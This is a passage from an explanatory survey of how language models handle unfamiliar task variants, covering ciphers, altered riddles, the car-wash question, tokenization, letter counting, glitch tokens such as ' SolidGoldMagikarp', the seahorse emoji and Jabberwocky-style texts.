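The gap varied widely across other tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a conclusion follows from some premises fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the researchers rewrote the premises to contradict common sense. When asked whether a four-move chess opening was legal, it was right 87.8% of the time with the normal starting position. With the knights and bishops swapped, it was right 53.6% of the time, close to the 50% it would get by guessing, even though it could always say where the swapped pieces stood.

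### Ciphers with improbable answers

Changing the rules leaves some doubt about whether the model understood the new ones. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by keeping the task fixed and varying how probable the correct answer was as English text. One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so an unlikely sentence should be no harder to decode than a likely one.

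The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less probable set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). They then made the least probable set by shuffling the words of these sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly, but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

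McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate sentence fits the coded text, and the second how likely the sentence is in general. Only one sentence fits a rot-13 message exactly, so the second factor matters only when decoding is imperfect. Suppose a model's decoding favours the correct sentence over a near miss by 20 to 1, but the near miss is 100 times as common in English. The near miss then comes out five times as probable. One of GPT-4's real mistakes looks similar. The message began "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", and GPT-4 changed "Annathon" to "Annabeth" and "Copyright" to "prophetic".

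These messages were fully legible, unlike a smudged note, where a reader is usually right to fill in the gaps in the same way. A person who knows the cipher can decode them letter by letter. GPT-4 could identify the letters it needed, since it had spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words correctly in a separate test.

How common a task is also mattered. Shifting letters by two is no harder than shifting them by 13, but it is about 60 times rarer on the web, and GPT-4 did much worse at it. GPT-4 turned "Well, if they don't come, so be it" into "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion, but got the answer wrong when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. The researchers claim that rare tasks and improbable answers are harder for these models, not that the models can't handle them.

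A year later the same team tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For example, o1 correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters. Earlier models had done much worse on the second-letter version. But o1 was still less accurate when the correct answer was improbable. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

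Some of o1's apparent improvement may only mean that the tasks had become too easy. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1 was again better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also wrote more intermediate tokens for acronyms built from second letters than for ordinary ones, though its accuracy was nearly identical on both. It seems that reinforcement learning let o1 use extra steps to compensate for its bias toward familiar tasks, but did not remove the bias.

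### Irrelevant remarks in word problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made similar changes to GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics problems. It turned the problems into templates so that the names and numbers could vary while the solution steps stayed the same. It also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. A made-up example is "Ruth picks 12 pears on Monday and 15 on Tuesday. Four of Tuesday's pears are a little green. How many pears did she pick?" The answer is 27, but a solver may wrongly subtract the four green pears.

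The two changes had very different effects. With new names and numbers, accuracy stayed very close to that on the original problems. There is a statistical objection to making much of the small drops that did occur. A model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03

on a set of 100 questions, so the difference between two such sets has a standard error of about 4 points. A fall from 90% to 85% could easily be chance. If many models fall together, chance becomes a less convincing explanation, but new numbers can also be larger than the old ones, which makes the arithmetic itself harder.

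The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy much more, and newer models lost more than older ones. The added length alone doesn't seem to explain the drop. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) added harmless text of the same length as an extra clause, and accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points.

But a solver who subtracts the green pears may still have reasoned. Nearly every number in a school word problem is needed for the answer, so a child who wonders why the green pears were mentioned might conclude that they should be subtracted. The models may have learned the same convention, and the newer ones may have learned it better. If so, they are applying knowledge about word problems where it gives the wrong answer.

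### Riddles without the trick

Riddles make it easier to see a model's tendency to give a familiar answer, because that answer is often absurd once the riddle has changed. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL*. Eleven models solved the originals almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions.

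*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on famous puzzles with the difficulty removed, like the one with the farmer's bigger boat. Even reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. Every model did better when the same trivial problems were retold as stories that didn't resemble the famous puzzles. The logic was the same in both versions, so the models were able to solve these problems, and the famous wording had caused some of their errors.

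Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the days add up without a trick. Nine models answered each riddle ten times, and 100 people each answered six.

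| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. If a model could recite a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. This is some of the best evidence that memorisation causes the errors.

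The comparison has two limitations. None of the models wrote out intermediate steps before answering, so the result doesn't cover reasoning models used in the normal way. The researchers also excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, and those people are the most likely to give the famous answer out of habit.

People do get stuck on familiar solutions when they have had practice. In an experiment published in 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water using three jars. The first problems could all be solved by filling the second jar, then pouring off the amount of the first jar once and of the third jar twice. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, this gives 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. A later problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The long method still works, but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the long method kept using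 it, while people without the practice mostly found the short one. Many of the practised group then failed with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, where the long method gives 42 and the answer is 28 − 3. To compare people and models fairly on altered riddles, researchers would need people who know the originals by heart.

### Could the altered riddle be a misprint?

People don't normally ask how someone can arrive on Friday, stay three days and leave on Monday, so a reader who knows the original riddle may reasonably assume that the writer misremembered it and answer the version the writer meant. For a chatbot, this may even be the more helpful reply, since people probably misquote riddles more often than they change them on purpose to trick it.

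Fascendini and colleagues discuss a related objection, that expecting a trick is rational if nearly all riddles in the training data have one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether this riddle needs a trick. That doesn't quite answer the misprint objection, because someone who suspects a misprint has checked and decided that the text is wrong.

A better reply is that people who spot a misprint usually mention it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle* describes answers that are nearly identical to the original solution and sometimes don't acknowledge that the puzzle is different. In *The Riddle Riddle*, the prompt asked for "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation, which left little room for such a comment. Telling the models that the wording is deliberate would help settle the matter. If the errors then disappeared, the models had probably been correcting a supposed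 misprint, and if not, they had either missed the change or failed to use it.

The objection has no force against the arithmetic and cipher experiments, where the prompt states the rule explicitly.

### Walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026 a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. The question resembles a familiar type in which a short distance makes walking better, but it isn't an altered version of a famous riddle, so nobody could take it for a misprint.

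Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports a larger test by Opper, a company that sells access to models. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models correctly chose to drive. Over ten runs, only five did so every time, and 33 never did. Three of those 11 were right half the time or less, and one model that had failed the single run was right in six of ten, so a single run could make a model look better or worse than it was. Opper also had the question put to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive.

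Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose to drive, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that one might need to drive the car into the wash, but still recommended walking.

That last answer suggests that the model had the relevant knowledge but that this knowledge didn't determine its choice. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) found the same model wrong in all 20 trials with the bare question. When told to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action, it was right 85% of the time. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that with the newer Sonnet 4.6, this instruction alone produced 100 correct answers out of 100. But when the instruction was placed inside the long instructions of a commercial product, between 0 and 30% of answers were correct.

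A correct answer is also ambiguous, because a model that always recommends driving would pass. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore built pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. For example, walking is fine if the aim is to buy a gift card at the car wash. They kept 100 of 141 candidate pairs on everyday subjects, requiring at least four of five human raters to agree on the better option. The table gives results for four of the ten models as of July 2026. The "demanding option" is the one the hidden requirement calls for, such as driving.

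| | Chose the demanding option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked first on an ordinary test, but nearly a fifth of the time it answered as if a requirement applied when it didn't. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. The best models still come close to those scores, which is hard to explain if they are ignoring the situation. Models did worst on questions like the car-wash one, where an object has to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time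 on average.

Li and colleagues also read off the probabilities that seven open models gave to "walk" and "drive" as the distance grew from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as a strict requirement, distance shouldn't matter on the trip to the car wash. In fact the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way on both trips, and the car wash lowered it by a roughly constant amount:

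log-odds of walking to the car wash ≈ log-odds of walking to the coffee shop − constant

For GPT-OSS-120B, the log-odds of walking 10 metres for coffee were only 0.9. Subtracting the constant of about 2.5 gives about −1.6 for the car wash, or a 17% chance of walking, so the model chose driving, the correct answer, at every distance. The other six models were more likely to choose walking at short distances, and did not switch to driving until the distance was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

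This is good evidence that the models weigh the car's presence against the distance instead of treating the car as decisive. It is weaker evidence that they differ from people, because nobody has asked people the question at different distances. Hardly any of the 28.5% who chose to walk 50 metres would choose to walk 20 kilometres, so the share of a large group choosing to walk would also fall as the distance increased.

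A much larger test gives lower scores. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, collected 1,145 requests with a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and with numbers that make the request look like a calculation problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps. But the procedure for building the test kept requests that a strong model had failed, so the failure rate is higher than it would be in everyday use. Like BullshitBench, the test has no sensible requests as controls. The more useful finding is that models that failed a request could often state the missing fact when asked about it without the surrounding task. GLM-5.1 went along with 86.2% of the impossible requests in which it had recognised the problem.

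### What a partial drop means

In most of these results, the models' accuracy drops but doesn't collapse. If models only recited, it should collapse wherever the recited answer is wrong, and if familiarity didn't affect their reasoning, it shouldn't drop at all. An exception is chess with swapped pieces, where GPT-4 was close to guessing.

A partial drop in accuracy could mean that a model reasons through some problems and recites the answers to the rest. It could also mean that the model uses the same method on all of them but carries out unfamiliar steps less reliably. Suppose that adding two-digit numbers takes four steps, and that one wrong step makes the answer wrong. GPT-4's 98.2% accuracy in base 10 then corresponds to 99.5% reliability per step, and its 38.6% in base 9 to 79% per step, since 0.79⁴ ≈ 0.39. GPT-4 could be using its ordinary method of addition in base 9 but making more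 mistakes about when to carry.

The errors help distinguish recitation from unreliable steps. Recitation should produce the famous answer, while unreliable steps should produce varied mistakes. The altered riddles look more like recitation, because most of the wrong answers relied on a trick that was no longer there. The ciphers look like a mixture, in which the model decodes as well as it can and guesses common words where it is unsure. Repeating each problem would also help. A model that recites some answers should get those problems wrong nearly every time, whereas one with unreliable steps should get most problems right on some attempts.

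The results count against A on its own, because a model that had learned only which phrases follow which could not reach 88% in base 9 after sixteen examples. The results fit B well if we add that abstract patterns work more reliably on material that resembles the training text. They are weaker evidence about C. A model that recommends walking might still represent the car as parked at home but give this less weight than the short distance, and a model that recommends driving might only have learned that errands involving cars usually call for it.

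A partial drop also doesn't show that a system lacks understanding, since Luchins's subjects understood subtraction. Testing what narrows the gap is often more informative. Worked examples narrowed it in base 9, and a new story narrowed it for the trivial puzzles, so in both cases the models had more competence than their first answers suggested. The gap has been harder to narrow for hidden requirements. Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions or to break the goal into parts, but none of these instructions made any model more than about four points better at telling when a requirement applied.

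## Strings the model can hardly read

McCoy and colleagues checked that GPT-4 could spell before they drew conclusions from its mistakes with ciphers. The check was necessary because a program cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it, so the model receives tokens rather than letters. Some of the strangest answers on record come from how the program cuts the text.

### How text becomes tokens

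Developers fix the list of possible tokens, the vocabulary, before they train the model, often using a smaller collection of text than the model is trained on. The usual method is byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters (strictly, bytes) and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbours into a new token until the vocabulary is as large as the developers want. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

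Suppose the whole collection is "her dry berry, her merry ferry", and we ignore spaces and punctuation. The pair "e" and "r" occurs five times, more than any other, so "er" becomes a token. The most common pair is then "r" and "y", which occurs four times and becomes "ry". Next, "er" and "ry" occur together three times, so they merge into "erry". To split a new word, the program applies the same merges in the same order, so "strawberry" becomes "s", "t", "r", "a", "w", "b" and "erry".

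Each token has a number in the vocabulary, and the model first replaces that number with an embedding, a long list of values that training adjusts. The model then works only with embeddings. The number for "erry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's.

### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

By 2024 a standard way to trip up a chatbot was to ask how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Most models answered 2, according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). The right answer is 3. One common vocabulary splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so a model has to know how many r's each token contains and add them up:

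r("str") + r("aw") + r("berry") = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

A person can read these numbers off the page, but a model has to have learned them from rhymes, typing errors, spelling lists and other text that reveals how words are spelled. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out that a model that doesn't know about the r in "str" goes wrong at the first token, however well it counts. It would then answer 2. A model would also answer 2 if it took the double r for a single one, or if it had learned what people reply when someone asks whether "berry" has one r or two. We can't tell from the answer alone which of these happened.

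The primer overstates the limitation when it says that models "cannot reason over the word because they only receive a number". In the primer's own remedy, you ask GPT-4 to list the word's letters and then ask how many r's are in the list, and it answers 3. The list gives the model separate letters to count, but GPT-4 could write it only because it already knew the spelling.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, looked for this knowledge inside 16 open models. They placed words in sentences that contained no question, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", and trained a probe, a small classifier, to read a property of the word from the model's activations. In all 16 models, the probe identified a word's last letter more often than a guess based on crude facts such as the word's length. About 70% of that advantage was already in the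 embeddings, so training had put spelling into them even though the model's input doesn't show it. This is only loosely like the octopus working out something about coconuts, because plenty of text spells words out.

A model that knows a word's letters may still be unable to count them. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave twelve open models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the models did little better than the 33% expected by chance. Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same number, usually 1, which is right for a third of the prompts without any counting.

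Datta and colleagues argue that the models often compute the right count and then lose it. Their probes could read the count from the early and middle layers, and a few components in the last layers lowered the probability of the right answer. The probe results are weaker evidence than they seem that the models computed the count, because words with three r's tend to be longer than words with one, so a probe may be picking up length. When Acharya and colleagues probed for counts, they got a usable measurement only after choosing examples in which length and repeated letters didn't reveal the count. They also found that asking a question about a word's letters adds information in the later layers, and adds more in larger models. In the smallest model, the probe got less information about the last letter from the activations at the point where the model had to answer than from the word's own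 tokens, but in the largest model it got more. The measurements don't show whether the largest model had computed something or only rearranged information it already had.

The reasoning model o1-preview answered that "strawberry" has 3 r's without being told to list the letters, though it took about 22 seconds. The question is now nearly worthless as a test of current models, because the word and its answer have been all over the web since 2024. A rarer word, or "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r, would be a better test.

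Current models still have trouble with long counts. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had models count repeated items in a list. One frontier model counted correctly, with a few slips, up to 317 items and then failed abruptly. Another could count the letter a up to 89 times when commas separated the items, but only up to 19 when section signs did. The counting task is the same in both cases, so the input format must account for the difference, perhaps through the tokens it produces. Reasoning didn't generally help. Among 77 models that can run with or without it, the median change in how high they could count was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

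### " SolidGoldMagikarp"

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that GPT-3 and ChatGPT could not repeat certain strings. They had grouped tokens by the similarity of their embeddings and looked up the token nearest the centre of each group. The same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the space is part of the token), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT replied "distribute".

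Rumbelow and Watkins then ran all 50,257 tokens through an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 at temperature 0, prompting it to repeat each one. For "StreamerBot" one reply was "You're a jerk." For " guiActiveUn" the model wrote "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. In other replies it wrote that it had not heard, or spelled out an unrelated word. After a second round with ChatGPT, 374 tokens remained. Rumbelow and Watkins call 241 of these "merely confused" because they are fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". They call the other 133 or so "truly weird", and people now call these glitch tokens.

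GPT-3 repeated the vast majority of tokens without trouble, so its reply about the banana doesn't show that it had no idea what "repeat" means. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the vocabulary came from raw web text, while the model was trained on more carefully selected text. A string could then be common enough to get its own token but hardly occur in training. Readers who commented on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens of thousands of times, so their usernames appeared very often in the raw text, but in comments that anyone choosing good training text would want to drop.

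A token that never occurs in training leaves the model with two separate problems. On the input side, its embedding never gets a useful adjustment, so it stays near its random starting value or shrinks towards zero. The model receives a value that means nothing in particular. On the output side, training pushes the token away. If the loss uses natural logarithms, its slope with respect to the score zᵢ of token i is

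∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 if token i comes next, and pᵢ otherwise

Training moves each score against this slope, so a token's score rises when that token comes next and falls otherwise. If a token never comes next, its score only falls. Such a model can neither read nor write the string, so it is likely to have trouble repeating it.

Some of these tokens probably appeared in training, but rarely. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and " Smartstocks" at one point as "406". A reader suggested that the model treated the names as numbers because they had appeared among numbers on r/counting. If so, ChatGPT had learned only a faint word association for these names. That would be an unusually pure case of hypothesis A, but only for a handful of strings.

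The insults also look less meaningful because many of these prompts gave different replies on different runs, even at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors decided between them. If so, "You are a banana" was one of several nearly tied replies from a model that had no basis for choosing among them.

One reader's comment supplied a control prompt, apparently by accident. He asked what would have happened if Paul Revere had shouted "two if by SolidGoldMagiKarp", with a capital K, and got a sensible reply about adding fantasy or humour to the event. A person would hardly notice the capital, but it breaks the string into ordinary tokens. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comment doesn't name the model and OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023.

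### A search across models

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned the discovery into a method for finding under-trained tokens. For most open models, they measured the length of each token's input embedding, since a token that never appeared in training tends to have a very short one. They then tested the most suspicious 2% with prompts that repeated the token many times, which would make a normal token easy to predict. If the model still gave the token a probability below 1%, they counted it as under-trained. They checked the method on OLMo, whose training text is public, and found that the embeddings tracked how often each token occurred in that text. Testing only the suspicious 2% found 175 under-trained tokens, compared with 191 when they tested the entire vocabulary.

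Every model examined had some tokens it could hardly read, typically 0.1 to 1% of its vocabulary. The best evidence about the cause comes from models that share a vocabulary. The makers of GPT-NeoX built its vocabulary from the same collection of text they used to train it, and the model had 10 confirmed bad tokens. OLMo used the same vocabulary with different training text and had 178. Likewise, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed bad token in GPT-J and Phi-2, which borrowed GPT-2's vocabulary, but not in GPT-2 itself. These models differ in other ways too, but a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used for training explains the pattern well.

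Land and Bartolo tested closed models by asking for help reformatting a list of passwords and telling the model never to change them. GPT-4 failed to copy many strings, such as " ForCanBeConverted". GPT-4o has a new vocabulary with new bad tokens, some of them apparently from Chinese advertisements. Strings that had confused Claude 2.1 had no effect on Claude 3, which also seems to have a new vocabulary. A current model that repeats " SolidGoldMagikarp" correctly may therefore still have bad tokens, but they will be different strings, and finding them takes a new search.

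### The seahorse emoji

There is no seahorse emoji, and the Unicode Consortium rejected a proposal for one in 2018. In 2025 people noticed that asking ChatGPT whether the emoji exists could set off a long, confused reply. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes ChatGPT repeatedly reversing its answer and offering one wrong emoji after another.

Here the model can read the question perfectly well, and the obstacle is at the other end. Theia Vogel, an independent researcher at the time, examined the case with the logit lens, a technique that turns a model's intermediate activations into word predictions as if each layer were the last. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation by Brian Huang along the same lines. To write a token, a model builds up a vector h, and its final layer compares h with a stored vector uᵢ for every token:

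zᵢ = uᵢ · h

For a seahorse emoji, h would be roughly "seahorse" plus "emoji". In a made-up example where h has three components (sea, horse, emoji), its value is (1, 1, 2).

| Candidate | Stored vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | (1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |

The real vocabulary has no seahorse emoji, so the model outputs a horse or a fish instead. It then predicts what comes after text that promises a seahorse emoji but shows the wrong animal. The continuation is quite likely to be an apology and another attempt, which fails for the same reason.

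This explains the floundering but not the initial "yes". *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes Vogel's two suggestions, that many people in the training data believe the emoji exists, or that models and people both infer that it does from the other sea creatures that have emojis. Either way, the model is wrong about a fact. Asking for only a yes or no would separate this mistake from the floundering, because the model could answer without producing the emoji. Researchers could also test Huang's explanation directly by adding a seahorse token to an open model, building its stored vector from those of "seahorse" and other emojis, and seeing whether the loop stops.

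Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly when heise online asked, but they also had information about the blog post on the phenomenon, so their answers may have come from it. The same doubt now applies to any newer model that answers correctly.

### Ruling out the format

In each of these cases, anyone who took the odd answer at face value would have misjudged what the model had learned, because GPT-4 could spell "strawberry" and GPT-3 could repeat a string. Firestone advises removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Here, that means putting the same content into different tokens, as Marcus and Davis did with their juror problem. Letter ciphers and long sums need this check because both depend on what is inside a token.

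Tokenization doesn't explain GPT-3's response to the grape juice prompt. The prompt consists of ordinary English words that must have appeared many times in GPT-3's training data, and continuing it requires no knowledge of how they are spelled. GPT-3 also had every token it needed to write that the drink tasted fine. The death in its continuation must therefore come from what it had learned about such stories or such drinks.

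## Invented words and text with its meaning words removed

Every word of the grape juice story appeared many times in GPT-3's training text, so the ending it wrote could reflect anything it had learned about those words. Researchers can rule that out by inventing words. If nobody had written "Gigamuru" before the test, the training text contains no phrases about Gigamurus, and a model that uses the word properly must get its meaning from the prompt. Models often do well on such prompts, so people who consider only failures miss some of the best evidence.

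An invented word can still carry associations, because the model receives it as a series of tokens it has seen elsewhere. "Gigamuru", for example, sounds a little Japanese.

### A new word in a sentence

OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, includes a small test of this kind. The researchers defined a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal from Tanzania and wrote a sentence about seeing some on a trip to Africa. They then defined five more invented words, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence using each one. In one, the narrator's father drives a Burringo (a car with very fast acceleration) to work. In another, the narrator loves playing a Gigamuru (a Japanese musical instrument) at home. The researchers ran the prompts in one sitting and didn't repeat or omit any.

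The researchers judged every sentence GPT-3 wrote to be correct or at least plausible. The most awkward used the invented verb "screeg", which means to swing a sword at something. GPT-3 wrote that "we screeghed at each other for several minutes", adding an h and an unnecessary "at".

Hypothesis A, that the model has learned only which phrases follow which, can't easily explain these sentences. But they show little more than that GPT-3 could identify what kind of thing each word named. People drive all sorts of cars to work, and the sentence about the Burringo doesn't depend on its acceleration. GPT-3 also copied some of its material. In its sentence about a yalubalu, a vegetable like a big pumpkin, the narrator tastes one on a trip to Africa. The trip appears in the whatpu example but not in the definition of a yalubalu. GPT-3 may have been following a pattern common in dictionaries, where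 a definition comes before a typical sentence. That would fit hypothesis B, that the model has learned abstract patterns that carry over to new words. A harder test would define the Burringo as fast in one prompt and slow in another, then ask whether it would beat an ordinary car to the end of the street.

A smaller model did worse on the same prompts. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reports that OPT 1.3B, an open replication of a small version of GPT-3, repeated the definition of one word, repeated the example sentence for another, and used "screeg" in a way that didn't fit.

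### Making a Jabberwocky text

Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" is full of nonsense words, but readers can tell that somebody kills something. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced words in ordinary texts with nonsense words and asked models to translate the results back into English. They showed examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

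*The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (Lupyan and Yang, 2026) describes a program that leaves numerals, punctuation and function words such as "the", "he", "into" and "must" unchanged. It replaces the stem of each remaining word with a random nonsense word but keeps endings such as -ed and -ing. "A boy walked into a store" becomes "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe". A word that recurs in the passage gets the same replacement each time.

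The researchers chose nonsense words that resemble few English ones, so their form provides very few clues to their meaning. The same nonsense word can also stand for different things in different texts. For example, "staught" replaces "United" in a passage about American law and describes a chair in a story.

### "He dwushed a ghanc zawk"

On its own, this sentence could mean that he bought a used book or ate a toasted bagel. Given the surrounding passage, which came from an unpublished text, the model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair", while the original was "He dragged a second chair". The table lists some of the clues in the passage.

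| Words | What they suggest |
|---|---|
| "He dwushed" | A male character did something in the past |
| "a ghanc zawk" | He did it to a single thing, which "ghanc" describes |
| "She ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down" | A zawk may be something you pull up before you sit down |
| "plonge to hers" | She has a zawk too, and his is probably next to it |
| "whemeed her a naif of phrave" | He may be pouring her a glass of something |

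The first two rows use only grammar and word order. The others also depend on knowing how people behave when they meet, and on recognising the passage as a story, which the past tense and quoted speech suggest. Each guess supports the others, since people who pull up chairs often pour each other drinks. A model could use all these clues, but nobody has traced which ones it did use.

### How much did the models recover?

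Lupyan and Yang ran the larger test, with 50 passages each from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. Their main results are for GPT-5.1, a reasoning model. To score a translation, they had another model convert the original and the translation into lists of numbers, u and v, which tend to be similar when texts have similar meanings. The score is

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Identical texts have a similarity score of 1. A vague translation might resemble almost any passage of its genre, so the researchers also compared each translation with a randomly chosen original from the same genre. The average similarity was 0.59 to the right original and 0.43 to the random one, so GPT-5.1 had recovered something specific to the passages.

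It is harder to say how much of the original meaning the models recover. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that between about 0.3 and 0.7, the similarity score can't separate translations with the right gist and wrong details from those with the wrong gist and a few right details. The average falls in that range. In one of their examples, more context raised the score from 0.37 to 0.64, but neither translation describes the original scene, an old mare grazing in a hillside pasture. One has a woman pacing a small room, and the other has a young person playing by a path.

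In another version, the researchers replaced every content word with "BLANK". This hides which words are repeated, including the clue that both characters have a zawk. On average, recovery didn't drop, which is surprising because words that occurred more often had been easier to translate. Some passages became unrecoverable, while others were recovered much better. Perhaps the function words often suffice to identify the kind of passage, and the model fills in typical details. Removing punctuation, or also replacing prepositions and auxiliary verbs, did lower the scores.

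Base models couldn't do the task, and instruction-tuned models without reasoning did it badly, so the result is weaker evidence about what next-token prediction teaches on its own. However, the only base model Lupyan and Yang list is a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and a base model may not treat "translate the passage" as a request. It might do better if given a few worked examples first.

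### Had the models recognised the texts?

A model might recover a passage because the original was in its training data. Models identified Carroll's own poem even when nearly every word had been replaced with "BLANK", and GPT-5.1's translation of a passage from *Great Expectations* scored 0.99.

To rule out that the model had seen the original text in training, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas used a sports article on the day it appeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly translated "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as "88 receptions for 884 yards". The numbers probably helped, because about ten yards per catch is normal in American football. Lupyan and Yang also paired nine unpublished student essays with published texts on the same topics. The essays scored 0.61 on average and the published texts 0.69. The difference could be due to chance, but nine pairs are too few to rule out that the model did better on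 texts it had seen.

A model may already know about the subject of a text it has never seen. One of the student essays describes a film about a man called Chow Mo-wan, whose name was changed to "Wourge Phrear-gwurr", and the model's translation calls him Chow. The model couldn't have worked out that name from grammar. The hyphen may have suggested a Chinese name, but the model may also have recognised the plot of Wong Kar-wai's film *In the Mood for Love*. Because the essays are unpublished, the model can't have been reciting the passage, but it could have used what other people have written about the film. Passages about events that the writer made up would be a better test, and the story with the two chairs may be one.

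### Languages described in the prompt

A Jabberwocky text keeps English grammar, so the model only has to work out the vocabulary. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) went further by describing the rules of fictional languages in the prompt, without examples of correct output. In a 2021 paper, Emily Bender and others used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together by probability, without regard to meaning.

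In one experiment, models wrote stories from three prompts. The first was a request for an ordinary English story. The second was the same request with a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. The third included the same list, but described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language, with an instruction to write in that language. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare letter pairs was 0% with the first prompt, 0.2% with the second and 57% with the third. A model that simply echoed its prompt should have given similar results with the second and third, so the difference must come from the wording about the list.

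The one base model, a version of Llama, did much worse. Its share was close to zero in all three conditions, and its results in the third were not reliably different from those in the second. These results give little support to the researchers' claim that the parrot view fails even for base models.

They also asked for translations between two invented languages. In one task, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark the past, present and future in the first language, but the future, past and present in the second. A model that copies the endings therefore gets every tense wrong. All five systems came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, but copying parts of the prompt would probably also beat random strings.

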